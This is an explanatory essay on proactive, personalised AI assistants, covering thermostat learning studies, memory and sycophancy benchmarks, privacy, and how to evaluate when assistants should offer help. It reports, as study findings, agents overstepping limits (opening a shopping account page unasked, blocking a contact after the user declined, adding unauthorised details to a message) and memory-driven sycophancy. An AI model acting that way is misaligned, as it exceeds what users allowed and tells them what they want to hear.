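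The researchers also showed pairs of replies to 34 real people, who preferred the personalised one in 62% of comparisons. But those replies had been personalised for the invented profiles, so this result can't show that the assistant understood the participants. When participants explained their choices, most cared about the same things, such as timing and control, but wanted different amounts of them. An assistant can therefore learn from other people what to pay attention to, but it still has to learn how much of each thing a particular user wants. In a second test, participants whose assistant adapted to their ratings reported more trust and satisfaction than those with a fixed one, though each group had only about eleven people.

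### What the Nest learned from its owners

For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people from 19 households that were among the first to buy the Nest thermostat. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. The participants were mostly well-off and good with technology, and 18 of the 19 people in charge of the thermostat were men. They liked the device's design and being able to control it from a phone, but they disagreed about how well it learned. Nine participants said that it remembered their settings well enough, and eight said that it didn't work well.

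One man was satisfied with his Nest thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay, and the family had turned the temperature down for her. The Nest added the lower temperature to its schedule because it recorded the setting they chose but not the reason. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Users correct the thermostat by turning its dial, but it also learns from those changes, and here it learned the wrong preference.

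Yang and Newman propose letting users flag exceptions so the device doesn't learn from them. Flagging exceptions takes less work than approving everything the device learns. But Yang and Newman admit that people may not know at the time whether a change is an exception. The family might have guessed how long the daughter would stay, but someone who begins working late during a busy month may still be doing so a year later.

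Making old evidence count for less helps an assistant adapt when habits change, but it also makes temporary changes more likely to mislead it. Suppose the mail assistant gives each new meeting a weight of 10% in its estimate of the user's preferred hours, and reduces all earlier weights to 90% of what they were. If someone who has always met in the afternoon switches to mornings, mornings outweigh afternoons after seven meetings. With a weight of 30%, this takes only two meetings, but then two early calls in one unusual week are enough to make the assistant favor mornings. No single weight solves both problems. Xuan and colleagues' assistant weakens a learned adjustment only when no recent feedback supports it, which protects preferences that the user keeps confirming. A mail assistant could also keep separate records of this week and the past year, and ask the user when the two differ.

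When people share a device, it can learn preferences that none of them hold. One of the Nest owners programmed his schedule by hand because he thought his family set the temperature too high or too low, and he didn't want the device to learn from them. If one person likes 18 degrees and another likes 22, a device that averages their adjustments settles on 20, which neither of them chose. Separate profiles would help if the device can tell who is turning the dial, but the household still has to agree on a rule for when both people are in the room.

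A tool's own actions can also distort what it learns, as the experts' advice did in the Lumière study. The Nest's Auto-Away feature saved energy when the motion sensor detected nobody at home. In one household it switched on while people were in, so they kept pressing the device to show they were home. Later it seldom switched on at all, and the owner suspected that the household had taught it not to. Months later he decided that the device was just badly placed to detect movement, but he had no way to check either explanation.

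The mail assistant could do something similar without anyone noticing. Suppose the user has no preferred time of day, but their first two meetings happen to be in the afternoon. The assistant then offers only afternoon times, and the user accepts them. After twenty meetings, its records suggest that the user always prefers afternoons. To avoid this, the assistant should record which times it offered as well as which one the user chose, and sometimes offer a morning. It should also give more weight to times the user chooses without a suggestion than to times they accept from a list.

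### When people act on impulse

Many participants had bought the Nest to save energy, yet they mostly adjusted it for comfort. One man woke up freezing and turned up the heat from an iPad beside his bed. A thermostat that copies such adjustments learns what people want when they are cold, which may conflict with their original goal of saving energy.

Even a steady habit can be a poor guide to a user's preferences. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, describe a woman with an ordinary thermostat who normally turned it up from 64°F to 70°F when she got home in winter. Once she forgot, and realised only after her husband remarked on the cold two days in a row. A learning thermostat would have recorded 70°F as her preference, though she had been comfortable enough at 64°F not to notice.

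*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a media platform that tries to make its users better off but can observe only how much they use it. Each user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. The impulsive side keeps the user on the platform while the content is tempting enough. Once the temptation lapses, the deliberate side decides whether to stay.

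Suppose the first item in a news feed is worth 5 points to the user, and each later item subtracts 1 point. If each item has probability $p$ of tempting the user into reading another, they read $1/(1-p)$ items on average.

| Chance of reading on | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | −4 |

More tempting content makes each visit longer and less valuable. By the last row, a user who thinks ahead would stop opening the feed. Until then, the platform's figures keep improving, so its designers may believe they are giving people what they want. People may also stay longer because the items are more valuable to them, and the designers can't distinguish the two cases by the length of a visit.

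The obvious remedy is to ask people what they want when they are not being tempted, but their answers can also mislead. Someone may say they want to read long reports and never open one. Designers also have to be careful about deciding which of a person's preferences are the real ones, since a user who watches silly videos after work may have deliberately chosen to.

ThermoCoach, a later system, gave people such a chance to choose. It used sensors to learn when a house was usually empty, then emailed its owners three possible schedules alongside their current one. Each suggestion came with its expected energy saving and effect on comfort. Owners could activate a schedule with one click, edit it or do nothing. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) describes a 12-week trial in which every home had a Nest. Homes that received these suggestions saved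 4.7% more energy than homes where people programmed the thermostat by hand and 12.4% more than homes where they used its automatic features. People in eight of the 13 homes with suggestions adopted a new schedule.

The trial was small, and its participants were unusually well educated, so the exact savings may not carry over to other households. The trial also doesn't show that the Nest wasted energy. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, an analysis of an electric utility's trial in Washington State from 2013 to 2015, found significant savings in the average home, though savings varied widely between homes. A Nest may well save energy compared with the thermostat it replaces, but less than it would with a better schedule.

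ThermoCoach also depended on people reading its suggestions. When Yang, Newman and Forlizzi interviewed 15 people from nine of the original Nest households after 12 to 21 months, they found that people had stopped paying much attention to the device and were missing chances to save energy. People would probably also stop paying much attention to a mail assistant that asked them to review their working hours every month. Asking only when something has clearly changed would demand less of them.

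### Memories used where they don't belong

AI assistants now keep written memories of their users, so they can learn from a single remark instead of weeks of behaviour. They also tend to bring up these memories too often. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models with four memory systems on 1,700 questions designed to reveal three faults: mentioning irrelevant personal details, giving nearly the same answer to different questions, and agreeing with the user too readily. Adding memory lowered the models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%.

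Part of this drop was inevitable, since a model without memories can't mention one at the wrong time. The drop probably also occurred because the memory systems retrieved something even when nothing stored was relevant, and the models gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. The more elaborate memory systems generally did worse than a simple search of past conversations.

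*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on whether memories from one part of a user's life affected answers about another. For example, a remark about education might affect a reply about health. It also tested whether a user's stored beliefs made a model too agreeable, and whether the model used helpful memories. The median failure rates were 53% for intruding memories and 97% for agreeing too much. The table gives the failure rates of four of the models.

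| Model | Irrelevant memory intruded | Agreed too much | Missed a useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |

The researchers searched for situations that made models fail, and in the first two columns they counted a failure if even one of three replies was bad, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users meet the problem. They are more useful for comparing models. GPT-4o rarely used memories where they didn't belong, but it also missed more than half of the useful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all of the useful ones, with few intrusions.

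Filtering memories before the model sees them reduces intrusions, but it also makes the model miss more helpful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories whose wording closely matched the question, intrusions fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Using another language model as the filter reduced intrusions only to 31%, but missed memories rose less, from 19% to 27%. ProAgent instead groups preferences by situation, so it uses shopping preferences only in a shop. On a public test set, this made its decisions about when to help up to 13.9% more accurate than those of alternatives that used every preference or a random selection.

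### Private information in the wrong setting

An irrelevant memory is mostly a nuisance while only the user sees it, but it can do harm once the assistant writes to other people. Suppose the assistant learns from an email that its user has a hospital appointment on Wednesday, and a client asks to meet that afternoon. Replying "She's at the hospital" would truthfully explain the refusal, but the user may have told only her family. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information should follow the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a test called CIMemories, which applies this theory to 147 personal attributes that a model should disclose or withhold depending on the situation.

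The assistant therefore needs to store each fact along with where it learned it and who may know it. For most invitations, it could avoid the problem by sending only the times when the user is free. Some information is safer not stored at all, because the assistant then can't disclose it.

Users can't easily judge what they are revealing, since a model can combine details that seem harmless one at a time. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. From these conversations, GPT-4.1 Mini inferred each student's political views, and 71% of the students judged the result at least somewhat accurate. The students could delete any exchange they didn't want in the study, but only six did, removing 14 queries in total.

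Keeping the user model on the user's device reduces the risk that a company will misuse it or lose it in a breach. ProAgent can run on a laptop without sending data elsewhere, and its stored preferences take up only 86 kilobytes. Xuan and colleagues likewise keep each user's adjustments on the phone. But local storage doesn't stop the assistant from telling a client about the hospital, and it offers little protection from someone who shares the device.

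### Agreement mistaken for service

People often like being agreed with, so a model that tries to please its user may tell them they are right when they aren't. Researchers call this sycophancy. Jain and colleagues tested whether knowing the user makes it worse. They asked models for personal advice and measured how often the replies found no fault with the person asking. When the models had a memory profile of a student, such agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after conversations that didn't come from a real user, which suggests that a long conversation can have this effect without any knowledge of the person.

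Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, traced much of the problem to what memory systems store. They wrote conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question it would otherwise answer correctly, to see whether it gave the user's wrong answer instead. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it used Mem0, a memory system that stores short notes. The rise was much smaller on scientific and medical questions, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

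The notes tended to keep the user's belief and leave out the reasons against it. Suppose a user complains that budget meetings are pointless, and the assistant replies that the last one caught an expensive error. If the assistant stores only the complaint, it may later advise the user to skip the next meeting. In the study, the rate with Mem0 was almost the same whether the assistant had supported or criticised the mistaken belief. But when users accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%, because the notes recorded their change of mind.

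In a further test, warning the model that memories might be mistaken reduced the rate from 41.0% to 26.5%. Replacing the notes with a summary of what the user and the assistant had said reduced it to 12.8% and slightly improved the model's recall of facts. The summary had no way to reconcile new information with old, so Bensal and colleagues don't present it as a finished solution. Still, the result shows that an assistant can remember its user without agreeing so much. Memory can also improve answers, since a correct stored belief led models to fix most of their wrong answers to moral questions.

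### Whether personalisation helps people decide for themselves

A tool that treats everyone alike still reflects someone's preferences, usually its developer's or an average user's. People with unusual hours or needs have to correct it constantly or adapt to it. A tool that learns their preferences spares them this work and lets them focus on decisions they care about, which was Pattie Maes's argument for delegating to agents.

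Critics worry that a tool built on past choices makes it harder to choose differently. A user who sees only afternoon times has less reason to find out whether mornings would suit them. The same applies to opinions. When the models in Jain and colleagues' study had accurately inferred a student's political views, their explanations of political topics reflected those views more closely. The student may have found these explanations clearer but was less likely to encounter an unfamiliar argument.

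Both arguments are partly right, and much depends on what the tool does with its knowledge of the user. The Nest changed the temperature based on what it had learned, often without its owner understanding why. ThermoCoach's suggestions were just as personal, but they gave owners options they hadn't considered, and some owners learned that they were saving less energy than they thought. A mail assistant could do the same by explaining why it suggests an afternoon meeting ("you usually meet after lunch") and showing a morning time that is also free.

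## Testing whether a tool anticipates needs correctly

A developer who has taught a mail assistant its user's habits still has to test how often the user wants what it offers. A demonstration can't measure this, because whoever prepares it chooses moments when help is welcome. The test also has to include the far more common moments when the assistant should do nothing, such as when the user is reading a newsletter or clearing out old mail.

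### How a 90% detector can be mostly wrong

A user who receives 40 messages each working day gets 1,000 in five weeks. If the user arranges a meeting after only one message in twenty, they want help after 50 of those messages. Suppose the assistant correctly offers help after 90% of those 50 and correctly stays silent after 90% of the other 950.

| | User wants help | User doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
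| Assistant makes an offer | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Assistant stays silent | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 offers are useful, because the assistant has nineteen times as many opportunities for a false alarm as for a useful offer. For four in five offers to be useful, the assistant could make only about 11 unwanted offers alongside those 45, so it would have to stay silent after about 98.8% of the 950 messages where an offer is unwanted, instead of 90%.

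Bayes' rule implies that the share of useful offers depends on the base rate, or how often the user needs help, as well as on the assistant. On a test with equal numbers of moments when the user does and doesn't need help, 90% of this assistant's offers would be useful. In the user's real inbox, where help is needed less often, 32% are useful.

| Measure | What it counts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
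| Precision | Offers that the user wants, as a share of all offers (45 of 140, or 32%) | Every missed chance to help |
| Recall | Wanted help that the assistant offers (45 of 50, or 90%) | Every unwanted offer |
| False-alarm rate | Moments with an offer, among those when the user wants no help (95 of 950, or 10%) | How many such moments there are |
| Acceptance | Offers that the user accepts | Whether the user needed the help, or read it first |
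| Timing | Offers that come neither too early nor too late to be useful | Whether the help was any good |
| Completion | Tasks that end correctly | How often the assistant interrupted, and whether the user would have been quicker alone |

Researchers don't use these names consistently. Some call the unwanted share of all offers the false-alarm rate, which would be 68% here instead of 10%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 90% in this example, but an assistant that never offered anything would score 95%.

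Many papers report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and comes to 47% here. It doesn't count the times a program correctly stays silent. Suppose half the moments in a test call for help, and a program always makes an offer, and makes an acceptable one whenever help is needed. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 66.7%, even though it never distinguishes moments that call for help from those that don't. Several published F1 scores are close to 66.7%.

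### Tests on recorded activity

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced ProactiveBench in *Proactive Agent*, and later researchers have built on it. In the paper's opening example, which closely resembles the mail assistant, an agent notices an email in which John proposes a meeting and offers to schedule it. For the test, they recorded what people did with their keyboard, mouse, clipboard and browser, and turned the recordings into 233 events described in words. At each event, a model could propose a task or nothing. A separate model, trained on people's judgments, then predicted whether the user would have accepted.

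Qwen2-7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained further for this task, had the highest F1, 66.47%. GPT-4o scored 64.60% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.00%. Qwen2-7B missed no chances to help, but it made an offer at almost every event, and half of its offers were unwanted. Claude 3 Sonnet had the lowest F1, 31.65%, because it missed most of the chances to help. Yet it made the right decision slightly more often than Qwen2-7B, at 52.4% of events compared with 50.7%. Few people would want to use either model, and which one looks better depends on the measure.

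Many of the unwanted offers came before the user had given any sign of what they wanted. For example, when someone had only opened a code editor, GPT-4o-mini offered a quick-start guide. Allowing three suggestions at a time raised that model's F1 from 52.2% to 78.8%, because one acceptable suggestion was enough to count as a success, but the score didn't include the effort of reading the other two.

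These models are from 2024, and their scores are out of date. PRISM has since made far fewer unwanted offers on the same events, though different judges assessed its offers.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used longer recordings of real work. Volunteers, mostly students, let a program take a screenshot every second for more than 500 hours in total, and could delete anything they didn't want to share. The recordings contained 28,528 events, and in about a quarter of them the person was using an AI model. The test counts those as the moments when help was needed. A model has to predict from the preceding five minutes of activity whether such a moment has come and what kind of help the person will ask for.

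This is better evidence of need than a stranger's guess, but it doesn't quite show that an offer would be welcome. Someone who asks an AI model a question at five past three may have wanted to think about it alone until then. Someone who asked a colleague instead is also wrongly counted as having needed no help.

Deepseek-V3.2 was the most accurate without special prompting, at 64.4%. The six models had F1 scores between 66.1% and 69.7%. Always offering help would give an F1 of 66.7%, since the published scores imply that half the test moments called for help. Deepseek-V3.2 offered help in about 52% of the moments when nobody needed it. With the same error rates and a user who wants help one time in twenty, only about 8% of its offers would be useful, compared with 61% in the test. It might make fewer unneeded offers in real use, because the researchers chose test moments without a need for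 help that resembled the ones when people asked for it.

Llama 3.1 8B raised more false alarms when it reasoned step by step before deciding, though it seems reasonable to expect fewer. It offered help in about 97% of the moments that called for none, up from about 71% without the reasoning. In one of the benchmark's examples, a person was browsing with several tabs open. When a model answered directly, it correctly predicted that the person needed nothing. When prompted to reason, the same model suggested that the person might have too much information and want to compare the pages, and concluded that they needed help.

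The prompt may be partly to blame, since one of its steps is to analyse problems or needs that the user may have, and a model given that instruction will usually come up with something. Reasoning also affected models differently. It led Qwen3-VL-8B to make far fewer offers, but the model still offered help more often in moments that didn't call for it (about 35%) than in those that did (17%). PRISM made fewer unwanted offers when it reasoned about close decisions. A developer therefore has to test reasoning with the actual model and prompt. Three of the larger models needed 13 to 22 seconds to reason, by which time the user may have moved on.

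Training on real behaviour brought the clearest improvement. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 74.0% after training on 741 real examples, but only to 62.1% with the same number of artificial ones. One likely reason is that people turn to AI in bursts with long gaps between them, while the simulated requests were spread much more evenly.

### Tests in which the user can answer back

Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* that recordings of users can't provide a realistic test, because an assistant changes what people do and a recorded user can't respond to it. In their PARE-Bench, the language model GPT-5-mini plays the owner of a simulated phone. It has to move through the apps screen by screen, as a person would, and can accept or reject the assistant's proposals. The assistant can read everything on the phone but can't change anything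 until the simulated owner accepts a proposal. To succeed at one of the 143 tasks, the assistant has to notice a need, propose something the owner accepts and then carry it out.

| Model | Tasks completed, on average | Completed in all four attempts | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
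| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% |

The first two models completed the same number of tasks, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet interrupted the user a third less often. All the models were also erratic, which the average doesn't show. No model succeeded on every attempt for even a fifth of the tasks, and a user who can't predict whether the assistant will manage something has to check each time. Acceptance can also be a poor measure of success. The simulated user accepted nearly two-thirds of Qwen 3 4B's proposals, but the model completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks.

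PARE-Bench also gives some evidence about timing. Suppose an email arrives and the phone shows only its first line. If the assistant immediately proposes a meeting, the user can't judge the proposal without opening the email. For this reason, the simulated user ignored 18% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals and 23% of GPT-5's and went to find out more. LookOut's delay of a few seconds was meant to prevent this problem by giving people time to read the message.

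In *KnowU-Bench*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can tell one user's routine from another's. They invented a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother, and gave the agent a log of each person's past behaviour on an Android phone. In 64 proactive tasks, the agent got no instruction and had to decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. The right choice could differ between people in the same situation, because only some of them had the relevant habit.

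Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the 11 models, succeeding in 44 of the 64 tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, succeeded in 42 and did better on the harder half. A difference of two tasks is too small to rank the two models. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model from the same family as Qwen3.5-9B, stayed silent in 74% of the cases where it should have, but acted in only 32% of the cases where it should have acted.

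Chen and colleagues sorted Claude Sonnet 4.6's 20 failures by cause. In 12, the agent stepped in without good reason. In four, it did nothing when it should have acted, and in three, it failed to navigate the apps. In the last, it went ahead after the user had said no.

The examples are more alarming than the percentages. In one, neither the user's habits nor anything on the phone suggested shopping, but the agent decided that the user needed help with shopping, opened a shopping app and went to the account page without asking. In another, a text arrived saying "this is Bob, my new number". The agent asked whether to act, and when the user refused, it treated the message as spam and blocked the sender. Blocking Bob and showing an unwanted reminder each count as one mistake in the precision score, although only blocking Bob could make the user miss a call.

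### Why people reject help

The most recent of these tests is HALO-Arena, from October 2026. It has 400 situations in the lives of 50 invented people, each with mail, a calendar, messages, a wallet and files. Something in each situation may eventually call for help, such as a missing document for a trip. A model is given an account of what has happened up to some point, can search the files, and then acts or does nothing. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 trained annotators, rather than a model, judge 8,000 responses from ten models. When annotators rejected an action, they recorded whether it was too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much.

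| Model | Acceptable responses | Did nothing | Acted too early | Did too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9% | 30.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 31.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3% | 3.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.6% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8% | 3.9% | 27.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8% | 2.5% | 26.3% | 14.8% |

Of the rejected responses, 61.2% came too early or did too much. Acting too early was almost three times as common as acting too late. The two best models did nothing in about three cases out of ten, while most of the others almost always acted.

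In a comparison of two of Google's models, restraint helped more than it hurt. At 623 moments where annotators had judged both, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted far more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pro gained 5.9 percentage points from extra help that the annotators accepted, but lost 20.7 points by acting when they would have accepted silence.

Gemini 3.8 Flash also searched the files more than any other model, so doing nothing didn't mean it had ignored the situation. Across all the models, annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders when the model had read relevant records or files, compared with 40.8% when it hadn't. Part of that gap exists because better models look things up more. When Pei and colleagues compared reminders at the same moments and allowed for differences between models, a gap of about nine percentage points remained.

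Even well-timed help could fail. Rejected reminders mostly said too little to be useful, while rejected actions mostly went beyond what the user had allowed. In one case, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request about Saturday morning. Such details would make most messages more helpful, but the annotator rejected this one as excessive. A test that scored only whether the agent had noticed the need would have passed both models.

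Pei and colleagues warn that the situations don't reflect how often each need arises in daily life. They built each one around a possible need, but an ordinary day has long stretches without any. The models that rarely held back would probably look worse on such a day. Only one annotator judged each response, so a borderline judgment may reflect that person's taste.

### People using the tools at work

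None of these benchmarks can show whether people work faster or enjoy their work more. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, a study by Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Cornell, 16 employees of a large software company used a new text editor for a week. Participants designed their own AI helpers. They gave each one a role, such as finding claims that lacked evidence, and chose what could prompt it, such as a five-second pause or the end of a sentence. They also described in words when its help would be useful.

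At each prompt, a fast model read the draft and the last 15 seconds of typing, then chose up to two helpers. Each chosen helper appeared as a small tag beside the text, which faded after 15 seconds if the writer ignored it. If the writer clicked the tag, they got a suggestion phrased as a question, and they could also tell the helper to make the change.

The participants wrote for 66 sessions, averaging 17 minutes and 390 words. They rated their satisfaction at 8.16 out of 10, and it rose by about a third of a point with each session. Yet they often ignored the helpers to keep their train of thought. Those offers failed if judged by acceptance rate, but the writers seem not to have minded them. Ignoring a tag is probably much less annoying than having to close a window.

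The study was meant to explore designs, so it had no comparison group and no measure of whether the writing improved. All the participants used AI for writing at least weekly and had designed the helpers themselves, which may have made them more forgiving. Someone whose employer switches on the same feature might rate it differently.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested an AI assistant with programmers during their normal work. JetBrains, which makes programming software, added the assistant to one of its code editors, and 15 professional developers completed a five-day trial. The assistant offered to improve their code after a commit (saving a finished set of changes to the project's history), when a request to the AI was ambiguous, and just after they turned down a change the AI had proposed.

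| When the offer came | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After a declined change | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Programmers were most receptive to the AI's offers just after finishing something and least receptive after rejecting its work. One compared the offers that followed a rejection to advertising. This fits the earlier research on waiting for a natural break. But timing may not explain the whole difference, because the offers also differed in content. The one after a commit was a review of finished code.

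Programmers took 45.4 seconds on average to respond to code from a conversation that the assistant had started, compared with 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions fitted what people were thinking about, but people may also bring their harder problems to the AI themselves. The timer stopped only when someone accepted or copied the code, so the averages leave out suggestions that people abandoned. A quick response could also mean that someone accepted the code without checking it carefully.

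About two-thirds of the developers said the assistant helped them finish tasks faster, though only 27% rated its suggestions as reliable. People were using it on 18 computers on the first day and 8 on the fifth. The share of offers that people opened stayed steady over those days, but this may be because people who found the offers annoying had stopped taking part.

Other experiments suggest that timing matters. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a 2025 study of 65 people by Chen and colleagues, in which 90% preferred a programming assistant that followed the state of their work, against 47% for one that made suggestions persistently. They also cite a two-month trial by Al Awad and colleagues, who used feedback from developers to adjust how long the software waited before suggesting code. Acceptance rose from 4.9% to 18.6%. At the higher rate, developers would accept as many suggestions out of 263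 as they previously did out of 1,000, so they would have far fewer to reject.

*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) aims to reduce "blind rejection", in which developers dismiss a suggestion without reading it because it came too soon. The system in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) withholds suggestions while a developer is typing fast or correcting many mistakes.

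An unwanted offer may do harm that these counts don't include. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research by Meyer and colleagues in which programmers interrupted on screen took 10 to 15 minutes to recover if they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes if they were working on a program's architecture or security. If a dismissed offer has even a small part of that effect, most of the lost time comes after the programmer has closed the window.

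### What each kind of test can establish

Simulated users cost little, so a developer can run the same situation hundreds of times. They help find gross failures, such as acting after a refusal, before those failures affect real people. They are less reliable for judging whether an offer is welcome. When Lu and colleagues compared possible judges for ProactiveBench, GPT-4o approved every unneeded offer that their human annotators had rejected. The judge they trained on human decisions agreed with the annotators in all those cases, though the whole check covered only 120 examples. A developer who simulates users with a model that lacks this training could overestimate how welcome a tool's offers are.

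Simulation is more reliable for comparing assistants than for predicting how well one will do with real users. Nathani and colleagues found that their ranking of assistants stayed the same when a different model played the user. But they acknowledge that simulated users don't get tired, multitask or vary in how much they trust software.

Human annotators can explain what was wrong with an offer of help, while a click on "dismiss" records only the dismissal. But the offer didn't interrupt the annotators in the middle of writing something, and they judge each offer separately, so the fifth in an hour counts the same as the first. For a personal assistant, the best annotators are the users looking back at their own day, though they may have forgotten why they were busy.

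Only a trial with real users can show whether small annoyances add up until people switch the tool off. Such trials tend to be short and small, and people who dislike the tool leave early. Without a comparison group, a trial also can't show what caused the result. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) addresses this by comparing three programming assistants. One is a visible agent that starts conversations, another makes timed offers without appearing as an agent, and the third only answers prompts. Comparing the first two helps separate the effect of the agent's presence and design from that of well-timed offers, a distinction that nobody could draw from the reactions to Clippy.

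### A test procedure for the mail assistant

Each kind of test makes up for some weaknesses of the others, so a developer can use them in order, starting with the ones that bother nobody.

1. **Measure the base rate.** With their permission, record when a few dozen users arrange meetings by hand over several weeks, and make no offers. Include people with different jobs. Count how many messages lead to a meeting for each person separately.

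2. **Set the limits in advance.** Decide how many unwanted offers a day are tolerable and which mistakes must never happen, such as writing to a client without permission. At 40 messages a day and a base rate of one in twenty, the 90% detector makes nearly four unwanted offers a day. The one that stays silent 98.8% of the time makes about one every two days.

3. **Replay the recordings.** Run the assistant on messages from later weeks than those it learned from, in their natural proportions. Compare it with a program that always makes an offer, one that never does, and a simple rule such as reacting to the name of a weekday. If it can't clearly beat the rule, it isn't ready. The sample has to be large, because a false-alarm rate of 1.2% produces only about one false alarm in 100 quiet messages.

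4. **Ask the users why.** Show them a sample of their own messages, including some after which the assistant stayed silent. For each decision they disagree with, have them say whether the offer was too early, too late, too much, too little or simply wrong. This also reveals missed chances to help.

5. **Simulate the whole task.** Let a model play the user, and run each case several times. Include ambiguous dates, refusals, private information and long periods when nothing is needed. Count a case as passed only if every run succeeds. Before trusting the simulated user's verdicts, check them against those from the previous step, especially on offers that people didn't want.

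6. **Run the assistant silently.** Install it for real users but record its offers without showing them. If a user arranges a meeting shortly after a hidden offer, the assistant was probably right. This catches problems that recordings miss, such as an offer that takes eight seconds to prepare and arrives after the user has closed the message.

7. **Compare weeks with and without offers.** Show the offers to each user in some weeks, chosen at random, and hide them in others. Measure the total time spent on arranging meetings, including reading offers and correcting mistakes, and count the invitations that turn out to be wrong. Ask about interruptions and satisfaction, and include everyone who switched the assistant off. Continue for at least a couple of months, since people can turn against a tool they liked at first, as one Nest owner did.

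8. **Repeat the test after every change.** A new model or prompt can shift the balance between silence and action, as step-by-step reasoning did in ProAgentBench. Keep the recordings from the third step, so that a developer can check a new version against them in an afternoon before any user gets it.

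## Why people stop checking automation that usually works

A mail assistant that does well in every test will still get some meetings wrong, and its user has to catch the mistakes. Someone who has just installed it probably reads each invitation before approving it. After 200 correct invitations in a row, they may approve the next one without looking. This could be carelessness or a sensible use of their time, and researchers have argued since the 1990s about how to tell which.

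### Relying on a tool too much or too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people treat automation. *Use* means choosing to switch it on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, so that people miss its failures or let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would help. Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate a job without considering how well people will perform the remaining work.

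Suppose a company has the assistant book everyone's meetings and tells the staff to read its reports. The staff have this task because it is the part of the job that remained, and nobody decided that it suits people. Some will skim the reports, and others will switch the assistant off even though it would save them time. Parasuraman and Riley likewise thought that abuse could lead to both misuse and disuse.

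In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See use trust to explain why people rely on automation too much or too little. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, one can occur without the other. A user may trust the assistant but still book a meeting by hand because it's quicker.

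Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a tool too much misuse it, as the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did when its navigation system failed and they didn't step in. The ship drifted off course until it ran aground. People can also trust a tool too little and give up its benefits, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers.

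Even if trust is right on average, it may not vary enough with reliability, which Lee and See call poor resolution. For example, a user might trust an assistant that is right 70% of the time almost as much as one that is right 99% of the time. Lee and See also want trust to be specific to each function and to current conditions. A user of the mail assistant should trust it with "Thursday 12 March at three" more than with "maybe Wednesday afternoon", and should probably look more closely when the colleague is writing from another time zone.

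People can base their trust on how well a tool has performed, on how it works, or on what its makers designed it to do. Most users of a mail assistant know only how it has performed, and they can infer little from 200 correct invitations about how it will handle an unusual message.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

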